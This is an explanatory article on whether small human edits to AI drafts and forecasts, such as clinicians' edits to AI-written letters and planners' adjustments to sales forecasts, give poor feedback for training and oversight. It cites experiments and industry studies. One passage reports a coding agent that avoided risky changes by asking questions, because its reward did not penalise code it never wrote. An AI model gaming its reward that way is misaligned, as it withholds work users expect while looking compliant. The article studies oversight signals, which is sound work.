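# Cosmetic overrides: whether small human adjustments to AI outputs degrade the feedback used for oversight

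## What are cosmetic overrides, and how do human edits become feedback?

A cosmetic override is a human edit to an automated system's output that leaves the important errors in place. Programs that draft letters, computer code or forecasts usually let users edit a draft before it takes effect. People accept an automated output more readily when they can adjust it a little, so designers have a reason to allow edits even when the edits correct nothing. Companies often log these edits and use the log to train later versions of the system, to judge the quality of its drafts, and as evidence that a human was in charge. How much small edits reveal about a system's errors is therefore a practical question for AI oversight, the work of checking what AI systems do and correcting them when they go wrong.

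Suppose a language model drafts a letter to a patient. The draft begins "Dear Patient" and gives the dose of a blood-pressure tablet as 50 mg, although the clinician prescribed 5 mg. The clinician finds the greeting stiff, changes it to "Dear Anna" and sends the letter without correcting the dose. The hospital's software stores the draft alongside the sent version.

The letter is invented, but it is based on real problems. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on a patient portal where AI drafts added errors and unnecessary details to doctors' messages. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments from physicians who use AI scribes, which are programs that draft the clinical note from a recording of the visit. Medication errors, including wrong doses, made up 18.5% of the safety-related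 comments.

Clinicians do catch many such errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, coded 713 edits by 73 clinicians and found that 27.3% concerned medication, while only 3.1% changed the note's warmth or politeness. In one of their examples, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg; in another, the clinician added a line saying the visit had been a pleasure. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* mentions a live trial in which physicians kept the pleasantries of the AI drafts and rewrote the substance. This is the reverse of what happened to Anna's letter, so the edit to her letter is probably not typical. Guo and colleagues could not determine how often a wrong dose survives review, because they sampled notes that clinicians had edited and did not check whether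 the final versions were correct.

### Edits, controls and signals

An edit control, which some researchers call an override affordance, is any interface feature that lets a person change an AI output before it takes effect. A corrective edit removes or reduces an error that matters, for example by changing a mistaken 50 mg to 5 mg. A cosmetic edit leaves such errors in place because it is too small or changes only style.

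Whether an edit is cosmetic or corrective depends on the errors in the draft, and the size of the edit is a poor guide. Deleting one zero would have corrected Anna's letter. But a planner who is allowed to change a sales forecast by only 2% can make only cosmetic edits to a forecast that is 40% too high, even though each edit changes a substantive number. Changing the greeting in Anna's letter would have been corrective if the draft had greeted the wrong patient by name. Nobody can sort edits reliably from the edits alone, without also knowing the right answer, such as the correct dose in Anna's letter.

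The clinician in the example had a full control, a text box that allowed any change, but made only cosmetic edits. If the hospital had instead locked the clinical paragraphs and left only the greeting and sign-off open, the clinician would have had a cosmetic control, an edit control whose limits allow only cosmetic edits. Both arrangements could produce the same letter and the same log entry, but the unchanged dose would mean different things. It reflects no human choice about the dose if the paragraph was locked, except perhaps the choice to send the letter at all. If the clinician could have changed it, it may reflect approval, haste or a failure to notice. Unlocking the clinical paragraphs would fix a cosmetic control, but it wouldn't help when a clinician who can already edit them only skims the letter.

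A log can also leave out some of the edits that users make. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system whose AI agents draft plans and emails for a user, a language model reviews the user's edits to the emails. It is instructed to record changes to format and style, such as "Best regards" becoming "Thanks", and to skip changes to content, such as dates. This is a sensible way to learn a user's tone, and the designers handle edits to plans separately. But if the same filter were applied to Anna's letter, it would record the new greeting and skip a corrected dose.

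The record of which outputs people accept, edit or reject becomes an oversight signal when an organisation uses it to train, monitor or vouch for a system. The override rate is the share of outputs that people change or reject. Anna's letter counts as one changed output, just as it would have if the clinician had corrected the dose.

### One record, three uses

The draft of Anna's letter and the clinician's final version form an edit pair, which developers value as a training example. In *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, a white paper from the scribe company Abridge, Oberst, Liang and Lipton call clinicians' edits "a rich signal for modeling purposes" and point out that editing is already part of the clinician's routine, so the supply of edits grows with use. Software companies also use edits for training. GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would train models on data from individual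 users of Copilot, its code-suggestion tool, unless they opted out. The list of data begins with outputs "accepted or modified by you".

The same record also serves as a measure of quality. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* uses "percentage edited" as its primary outcome. This is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the draft into the final text, divided by the length of the longer text. Suppose Anna's letter runs to 1,200 characters. Turning "Patient" into "Anna" takes six changes, or 0.5%. Correcting the dose would have taken one change, or less than 0.1%, so by this measure the stiff greeting was a bigger defect than the dose error. In the study, hospital doctors also compared the edited summaries without knowing who had written the originals.

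Such percentages depend on the editor as well as the draft. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words across 960 notes, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that spread may come from differences between specialties, and some surely comes from physicians' editing habits.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first built Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many of the accepted characters programmers keep.

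The record also serves as evidence of human control for a different audience of customers, managers and perhaps a court. Abridge (2025), a vendor, assures readers that "clinicians are always in control" and cites its product's auditability alongside that claim. An edit log could support only part of it. The log for Anna's letter would show that a person opened the draft, had the power to change it and changed something, but not whether that person read the line with the dose. The new greeting counts slightly against the system when an analyst computes the percentage edited, but in favour of the arrangement when a manager wants proof of human involvement, while the dose affects neither assessment.

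### How models learn from people

Developers have several ways of turning human behaviour into changes in a model, and the letter would have a different effect under each.

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further on example inputs paired with desired outputs, adjusting it so that those outputs become more probable. If the desired output is the letter as the clinician sent it, the model learns to write both "Dear Anna" and 50 mg. If the input contains the correct prescription, the example trains the model to write a dose that differs from it.

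In preference learning, the model trains on pairs of outputs and learns to favour the one people preferred. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, get these pairs from edits by treating the edited text as better than the draft. They have a good reason for this, since a user may improve a draft only partly, and the edited text is then a poor example to imitate even though it is an improvement. The sent version of Anna's letter is better than the draft, but both versions give the dose as 50 mg, so the comparison contains no information about the dose.

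Many developers train a separate reward model on human judgements to score a system's outputs. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the system then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the system step by step. Misra and colleagues describe a version of this for edits, in which the score is a cost that rises with the amount of editing. They call an unchanged draft an "empty edit" and give it a cost of zero. If the model had written "Dear Anna" in the first place and the clinician had sent the letter unchanged, the draft would have received a cost of zero despite the wrong dose.

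They assume that people edit a draft because it is deficient, and that more editing means a more deficient draft. This assumption has some merit, since a user who needs the text has a stake in getting it right, which a paid rater comparing two texts may lack. It is weakest when the user does not know that anything is wrong.

Much feedback comes from people who don't intend to give it. Abridge distinguishes explicit feedback, such as star ratings and reports of particular errors, from implicit feedback, such as the edits clinicians make to its notes. The simplest implicit signal is whether a user accepts an output. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the code editor Cursor trains the model behind its suggestions. In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer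 rejects, and zero for showing nothing, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, but neither figure measures whether the code was correct.

This kind of training can run very fast. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version of Composer, its coding agent, every five hours based on user responses. They track, among other results, whether the agent's changes persist in the user's code. They also report that Composer began to put off risky changes by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it did not write. Cursor's engineers noticed from their monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward,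 but a wrong dose that nobody notices causes no such visible drop.

### Three ways the feedback could fail

The studies above measured edits, acceptances and errors in separate settings. None traced a cosmetic edit through to a worse model or a missed failure, so the harms below are inferences, some better supported than others.

In the mildest case, cosmetic edits carry no information about errors. A developer who trains on thousands of changed greetings gets a model with better greetings. The harm comes when the developer assumes that so many edits must have revealed the system's faults.

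An edit can serve its user well and still be poor feedback. Anna may well have liked the new greeting, but a colleague of the clinician would have preferred "Dear Ms Hall", and a model that serves both can learn little from either. Corrective edits raise a related problem. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clinician who adds recent laboratory results to an AI summary when the model never had access to them. The addition is right for the patient, but training on it teaches the model to produce plausible results that it has no source for. Jeong and colleagues call an edit grounded when the information given to the model supports the new content. From a collection of 30,000 patient visits, they estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians had edited contained at least one ungrounded edit.

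It would be worse if developers or managers read unedited text as approved. A clinician left the 50 mg in Anna's letter unchanged, so both supervised fine-tuning and an edit cost count it as good text. In the feedback channel that Dai and colleagues studied, physicians left written comments on only 0.93% of 50,123 visits, and 415 of the 470 physicians left none. They warn that this does not imply a lack of safety concerns, since physicians may correct an error without reporting it. An unchanged sentence is somewhat better evidence of approval than a missing comment, because the clinician had to sign the note, but it still doesn't show whether anyone checked or even read the sentence.

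Reviewers who can adjust an output may also feel in control of it and examine it less. If so, the ability to edit would add errors to the record as well as fail to reveal them. Two related problems are automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even against the available evidence, and rubber-stamping, which is approving outputs without examining them enough to catch errors. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted patient letters, acknowledges that its workflow relies on reviewers to find every critical error, which automation bias may prevent in practice.

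Review can still work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed procedures that the AI had listed but nobody had performed; the least experienced physician left them in. But these reviewers all had an edit control, so neither result shows whether having one changes how closely people look. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the control to some reviewers and not others, then count the errors each group catches.

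## Why do people accept an algorithm more readily when they can adjust it slightly?

Several researchers have let some people edit an algorithm's output and prevented others from doing so. Most of them studied whether people would then use the algorithm, not whether people caught its errors. Their work began with a puzzle about forecasting, where statistical models usually predict things like exam results better than people do, yet many people still prefer human judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm especially after watching it make mistakes, even when they have also watched it beat a human forecaster. People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, a tendency the three researchers named algorithm aversion.

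Since nearly every forecasting model makes mistakes, algorithm aversion could put people off nearly all of them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether letting people change a model's forecasts slightly would reduce this aversion.

### The experiments on student scores

In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could also use a statistical model based on the same facts. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error.

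Most participants had to choose at the start between using the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 students. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule any 10 of the 20. They chose before seeing any forecasts, so they were responding to the prospect of making adjustments rather than to an error they had spotted. The remaining participants did not have to choose and could use the model's forecasts however they liked.

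The people who could adjust the model also made smaller errors and earned more. They were no better at forecasting than the people who couldn't adjust it, but more of them used the model, which forecast more accurately than they did.

Dietvorst and colleagues then asked how much control people need. They recruited 816 online workers for the same task, with a maximum bonus of 50 cents, and varied the limit on adjustments. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model. With limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did.

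A 2-point limit is almost useless for correcting this model. A forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles is still off by 15.5 after the largest permitted move in the right direction. Participants also had little money to gain. If the model made its usual average error on a participant's 20 students, the participant would earn 20 cents with or without moving every forecast two points in the right direction. The 2-point limit was therefore a cosmetic control for a typical error, yet it attracted about as many people as a 10-point limit. The experiment could have missed a small difference, since each group had only about 200 people, and the researchers tried no limit below 2 or above 10.

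Participants typically used only part of the adjustment they were allowed. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 5.00 percentiles under the 10-point limit, 2.61 under the 5-point limit and 1.33 under the 2-point limit. This surprised the researchers, who expected people with the tighter limits to adjust nearly to the maximum because those with the 10-point limit moved forecasts by 5 points.

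All three groups adjusted the same model, but an analyst who treated these average edits as feedback on the model's error would conclude that the error was almost four times as large in the 10-point group as in the 2-point group.

### What happens after people have used the model

The people in these experiments chose a method before they had tried it. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 online workers a method for ten forecasts, told them how well they had done, and let them choose a method for ten more. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged. A quarter could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely.

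People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with their method, and about equally so whether their adjustments were limited to 10 points or unlimited. They were only slightly more confident that the method performed well, and that difference could be due to chance.

For the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. The first group also thought more highly of the model relative to themselves. The study's design may partly explain these differences, because the people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so never learned how badly they would have done. The result is still slightly uncomfortable for oversight, because adjusting the model seems to have made people more willing to stop adjusting it. In this task, that was sensible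 because the model forecast better than they did.

The working-paper version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, also reported that being able to adjust a model made people more tolerant of its errors. The evidence was that their satisfaction and confidence fell less after they learned their results. The published paper drops this claim. Participants gave the later ratings after reading about two alternative methods, so those who had to use the unchanged model may have become less satisfied because they now knew about a method they preferred.

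### The case for small adjustments

Dietvorst and colleagues recommend that managers let people adjust an algorithm within limits, and their accuracy results support this. In the second round of the third experiment, people who relied on their own judgement were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 points, and 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely. The researchers concede that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but they think this is acceptable if people would otherwise ignore the model. They add that tight limits may do harm when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

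However, greater acceptance does not always improve accuracy. In one experiment in the working paper, 1,040 online workers ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. When people could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, 77% chose to use the model, compared with 47% when they could change none. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because some people used their ten changes to depart far from the model's forecasts.

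None of these experiments tested whether the adjustments were useful as feedback, either by retraining the model on them or by checking whether people had made their largest changes to its worst forecasts. The accuracy figures give some reason to doubt that they were. In the first round of the third experiment, where researchers assigned the methods at random, people who could move the forecasts by up to 10 points did no better than people who could not change them. In the second round, people who used the 10-point method moved each forecast by about 5 percentiles on average. If most of those moves had been in the right direction, their errors should have been noticeably smaller than the model's, but they were about the same, so the moves probably made the forecasts worse about as much as they made them better. Some edits may have been well judged, but a developer who trained on all of them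 would have learned little about where the model was wrong.

### Does the effect replicate?

Other researchers have found the basic effect in different tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 157 students at a German university to forecast a share price that averaged about €100. The students could rely on a forecasting program instead of their own judgement. When they could not influence the program, 44% relied on it, compared with 69% when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to €5. Their changes averaged €2.11 and barely changed the program's accuracy.

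*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. People were significantly more likely to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes. Graphs showing how the model worked had no significant effect. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that some people found and corrected the model's shortcomings, though some of the 68 may just have been lucky.

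The experiments differ a good deal in how much of a typical error people were able to correct:

| Task and source | Model's average error | Limit on each change | Limit as a share of the error | Chose the model with no changes allowed | Chose the model with changes allowed | Average change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student scores, laboratory (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 17.5 percentiles | 10 | 57% | 32% | 76% | 4.71 |
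| Student scores, online (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 17.5 percentiles | 10 | 57% | 47% | 71% | 5.00 |
| Same experiment | 17.5 percentiles | 5 | 29% | 47% | 71% | 2.61 |
| Same experiment | 17.5 percentiles | 2 | 11% | 47% | 68% | 1.33 |
| Airline passengers (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 4.3 ranks | 5 | 116% | 47% | 75% | 1.83 |
| Share price (Gubaydullina and colleagues) | €13.40 | €5 | 37% | 44% | 69% | €2.11 |

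In the airline task, the limit was wide enough to correct a typical error completely, and in the bike task it covered more than half of one, so it was reasonable to want such a control. Only the 2-point limit comes close to being purely cosmetic. There is therefore much less evidence that a nearly useless control attracts as many people as a useful one than that people like being able to make adjustments. Dietvorst and colleagues do report a similar result from a supplementary experiment that varied how many forecasts people could overrule.

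Gubaydullina and colleagues also let some participants influence the algorithm itself. Those who chose it could decide, once, how much weight it gave to market sentiment. In this group 58% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% of those who had no influence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people want the final say over the result. That may be right, but with about 50 people in each group, the gap between 58% and 69% could easily be chance. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review, is more favorable to this approach. It cites evidence that forecasters who can choose the model and its settings are more satisfied and make fewer adjustments later.

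### Controls that do nothing

Because adjustments can make forecasts worse, Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that future research could try giving users only the illusion of control. Designers have done something similar for years. CNN describes "placebo buttons", such as pedestrian-crossing and lift buttons that do nothing when pressed. The psychologist Ellen Langer told CNN that taking action gives people a sense of control, which feels good.

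*The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) tested the idea on social media feeds. People were more satisfied with a feed when it came with a control setting, whether or not the setting worked. When a setting did not do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if it was working at random. If users of an AI system do the same, they will never report some of its faults to the developer.

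The effect on satisfaction looks much weaker in a later experiment. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that only shuffled the posts, and the rest had no slider. The 2018 experiment had found that a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, which copied more of the original design, also found little difference.

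Hsu and colleagues think the original placebo slider may have been useful. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let people see more posts, even if it picked them at random. In the new feed, people could see more by scrolling.

The researchers also looked at why a placebo slider might work. Only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it, and those who did felt slightly more in control and more satisfied. People who left it alone were no more satisfied than people without one. Neither clicking a button that only swapped the first two threads nor shuffling the feed did much for satisfaction. The researchers' best explanation is that people expected the slider to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly. These results are a reason not to assume that any dummy control will keep people happy. They don't contradict the forecasting experiments, where merely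 offering a control changed what people chose, because choosing a method is different from enjoying a feed.

### Why people want to adjust

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but do not particularly want more of it. The similar results for the 10-, 5- and 2-point limits fit this conclusion. However, it describes the preference more than it explains it, and the researchers did not ask participants how much control they felt they had.

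People seem reluctant to commit to imperfect forecasts they cannot adjust, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or a person. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the human from 21% to 41%.

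Another possible explanation is an illusion of control, in which people believe they can influence an outcome when they can't. The best-known evidence comes from Langer's 1975 experiments, in which people were more reluctant to part with a lottery ticket they had picked than one they had been given. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may just like the ticket they picked, or expect to regret giving it up. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 people, they found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. In one experiment, people who picked their own lottery numbers rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people with random numbers. When choosers did feel more likely to win, it was because some of them already believed that certain options were better.

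Simmons also worked on the forecasting experiments, and the two sets of results fit together fairly well. Many people may already believe they can improve the forecasts, and a control lets them act on that belief but probably does not create it. Confidence in their own corrections cannot fully explain why people prefer an adjustable algorithm, because confident people should have found a 10-point limit much more attractive than a 2-point limit.

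People may also feel that an adjusted forecast is partly their own. Bohlen and colleagues mention this sense of ownership as a possible reason for the effect, but they did not measure it. It could help explain why people were more satisfied after adjusting forecasts. It is a less convincing explanation for the initial choice, which people made before adjusting anything, unless they looked forward to feeling that ownership.

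Another possible explanation is that people dislike pointless work. Gubaydullina and colleagues told participants that they would have to enter their own forecasts whichever method they chose, even though these entries would not count if they chose an algorithm they could not change. The first two student-score experiments also had this requirement. This might explain some of the reluctance to choose a fixed model, but in the third experiment people with a fixed model only had to look at its forecasts, and they were still less satisfied than people who could adjust theirs.

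At work, people also have a reputation to think about. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) argues that others can infer something about a worker's ability from whether they follow or override an algorithm. An employee might therefore change an output partly to show that they add something, and such an edit would provide little information about the system's errors. This motive probably mattered little in the experiments, where participants had no employer to impress. Dietvorst and colleagues write that a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative.

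## Do small adjustments improve forecasts?

Professional forecasters have adjusted the output of statistical models for decades. Many of them are demand planners, who predict how much of each product a company will sell so that it can decide what to make, buy and ship. Actual sales are known soon afterwards, so researchers can check whether each adjustment made the forecast more accurate. Clinicians' edits to AI drafts can seldom be checked against such a clear outcome.

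*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes how companies usually forecast demand. Software extrapolates each product's past sales to produce a "system forecast". Planners then review the forecasts for important products with colleagues from marketing, sales and production. They may change a forecast because they have information the software lacks, such as plans for a promotion, or because they think the software's forecast is wrong.

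Forecast value added, the usual measure of these changes, is the error before an adjustment minus the error after it. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, uses this definition and keeps every version of a forecast so that analysts can compare them. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a planner who raises a system forecast from 600 units to 650. If the company sells 580, the adjustment has increased the error from 20 units to 70, so the value added is −50.

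An adjustment in the right direction can also do harm if it is too large. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, divide each adjustment by the error it should have corrected:

β = (final forecast − system forecast) ÷ (actual sales − system forecast)

A perfect adjustment has a β of 1, and any β between 0 and 2 improves the forecast. A negative β means the planner moved the forecast the wrong way, and a β above 2 means the planner overshot so far that the forecast got worse. When an adjustment is much smaller than the model's typical error, overshooting is rare, so whether the adjustment helps depends almost entirely on its direction. A planner who chose the direction by coin toss would therefore improve about half of the forecasts.

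### Four supply-chain companies

Fildes, Goodwin and their collaborators collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer, all based in Britain. They also interviewed planners and sat in on meetings.

The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in another, perhaps because its four planners had to make over 26,000 forecasts a week. Because the retailer supplied more than four-fifths of the 66,068 forecasts in the working paper by Fildes and colleagues, the overall override rate was only 19%. The 2007 article's average of 75% roughly fits the manufacturers but not the whole sample.

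In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) report that about a third of the adjustments were below 10%. They think such small changes were unlikely to be responses to important new information. In their 2007 article, they write that planners sometimes seemed to want to "put their calling card on forecasts" to show that they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early on, then tire, feel that they have done enough to justify the meeting, and accept the rest unchanged. This is only an anecdote, but if it is right, some forecasts may have been left unchanged just because they came late on the agenda.

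The researchers divided the adjustments into a smaller and a larger half and counted how often planners had moved the forecast in the right direction:

| Adjustments | Smaller half in the right direction | Larger half in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

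Larger adjustments did better in every row. However, the "smaller" half includes some substantial changes, since the median upward adjustment at the manufacturers was about 20% and the median downward one about 14%. The table therefore provides little evidence about tweaks of 1% or 2%.

At the three manufacturers, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from downward adjustments. More than a third of the upward ones were in the wrong direction, and Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points if planners had made only the downward ones. They blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing may encourage. The published study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), likewise concludes that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy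 more, while smaller ones often reduced it.

The adjustments did contain information about the software's errors. When planners at the manufacturers raised a forecast, the software's figure had typically been 9.8% too low, and when they lowered one, 14.0% too high. But the raised forecasts were typically 9.4% too high. A developer could have learned from these edits that the software's forecasts were too low for some products, but would have greatly overestimated by how much.

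The forecasts that planners left alone were usually fairly accurate, but a few were very wrong. At the manufacturers, the median error of these untouched forecasts was 13.6%, compared with about 20% for the system forecasts that planners changed, so planners mostly intervened where the software was doing worse. But the few large errors raised the mean error of the untouched forecasts to 60.5%, higher than for the ones planners changed. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners sometimes failed to act even when the latest sales figures showed that a change was necessary.

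### Why might large adjustments do better?

Fildes and Goodwin think the explanation is that large adjustments are riskier for planners than small ones. Senior managers may notice if a large adjustment goes badly, so planners make one only when they have a very good reason, such as reliable news of a coming event. They may make a small one just to show that they have reviewed the forecast, or to hedge when they have heard something but don't quite believe it.

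This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure nerve or how good the planners' information was. The working paper uses the size of an adjustment as a stand-in for the reliability of the planner's information, so its results cannot show that reliability was the reason. Planners may also have made large changes where the software was obviously failing, which takes little nerve or inside knowledge. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than the system forecast.

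Comparing a forecast before and after an adjustment measures what the adjustment did to that forecast. But planners made small and large adjustments to different products in different circumstances, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of size. A company therefore could not improve its forecasts just by telling planners to make bigger changes.

Fildes and colleagues also tested what would happen if planners stopped making the smaller half of their adjustments. In held-out test data, they replaced those adjustments with the original system forecasts. At the manufacturers, the mean error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. The median error for upward adjustments fell a little, but the researchers concluded that preventing small adjustments was unlikely to improve accuracy overall. Some of the small adjustments evidently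 helped, especially the downward ones, which often moved a forecast in the right direction but not far enough.

The smallest adjustments did worse in data from the pharmaceutical company. *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change* (2020), a blog post by the software vendor SAS, cites an early version of the 2021 study in which fewer than 45% of the smallest adjustments improved accuracy. In the final version, upward adjustments of less than 10% increased the average error by 10.6%, while downward ones of that size reduced it by 3.4%. Downward adjustments of between 10% and 50% reduced it by 25.1%. Large adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy, since upward ones that more than doubled the forecast made it less accurate.

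Promotions are another exception. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) describes a study by Trapero and colleagues in which planners at a household-products manufacturer made large adjustments for promotions and made the forecasts much less accurate. The planners had real and important information but misjudged its effect. Perhaps planners need little courage to make a large upward adjustment when the marketing department expects a success.

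### How a useless tweak can look harmless

A small adjustment can contain no information and still do almost no damage. Suppose that a model's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 100 units, so that its mean squared error is 100², or 10,000. A planner moves every forecast up or down by 5 units, with no idea which direction is right. If e is the model's error (actual sales minus the forecast) and d is the planner's change, the new error is e − d. Then:

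mean of (e − d)² = mean of e² − 2 × mean of (e × d) + mean of d²

= 10,000 − 0 + 25 = 10,025

The middle term is zero because the changes are unrelated to the errors. The typical error (root mean squared error) rises from 100 units to about 100.12. An analyst would need roughly 6,400 forecasts for the expected increase to be twice its standard error. The override rate is 100%, so a manager who took each change for a correction would believe the planner had corrected every forecast.

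The middle term reflects how informative the edits are, and it is positive when planners tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. Adjustments reduce the mean squared error only if this term is larger than the last one, which is the error added by moving the forecasts in any direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, a planner making 5-unit changes would have to choose the right direction about 52% of the time to avoid increasing the mean squared error. A planner who was always right would reduce the typical error only to about 96 units, because each change is so small.

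The share of adjustments that improve a forecast is a poor way to tell useful edits from useless ones, because it gives a slight improvement the same weight as a huge one. This makes it easy to mistake random tweaks for skilled work. About 49% of the random tweaks would bring a forecast closer to actual sales. Fildes and Goodwin found that 51.3% of adjustments did so at the pharmaceutical company, where planners were trying to use their knowledge of the market. Those planners were not just guessing, since their adjustments reduced the median error from 17.3% to 14.3%, and the most successful changes tended to be large.

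As in the student-score experiments, the size of the edits would also mislead a developer who used it to measure the model's error, because 5 units is one-twentieth of the typical error here. Forecasters can avoid this mistake because they eventually learn the actual sales and can train the model on those. With a patient letter or a clinical note, the developer may have only the edited version to treat as the correct answer.

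### Larger and more recent studies

The evidence now covers many more companies. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward adjustments, particularly large ones, usually improved it.

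There was only weak evidence that planners effectively used relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues. Even so, a statistical correction for the planners' biases improved the adjusted forecasts. Flawed edits can therefore be worth keeping if their flaws are consistent, but finding a consistent flaw requires comparing the edits with outcomes.

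A 2015 experiment by Fildes and colleagues suggests what the less useful cues might be. Participants adjusted forecasts for a coming promotion using sales histories and the sort of written information planners receive. The size and timing of the last promotion strongly influenced them, even though the researchers considered both irrelevant. Participants also consistently underestimated the effect of promotions, whereas the planners in Trapero's study overestimated it, so a developer could not assume that edits always err toward optimism.

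Better software may leave planners less to correct. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts of daily sales in the shops of a large European retailer. On average, planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy. Planners made large increases more often than large decreases, but the increases were often inaccurate and the decreases were generally better.

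*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from Hoberg's university, KLU, adds that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that half of those changes were improvements. Planners tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the AI had already taken into account. When they knew something the AI didn't, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70%. If the overall rate was 50%, the remaining changes must have made forecasts worse more often than better. A single company's log can therefore contain both valuable and harmful changes, which can't be distinguished from the 50% average alone.

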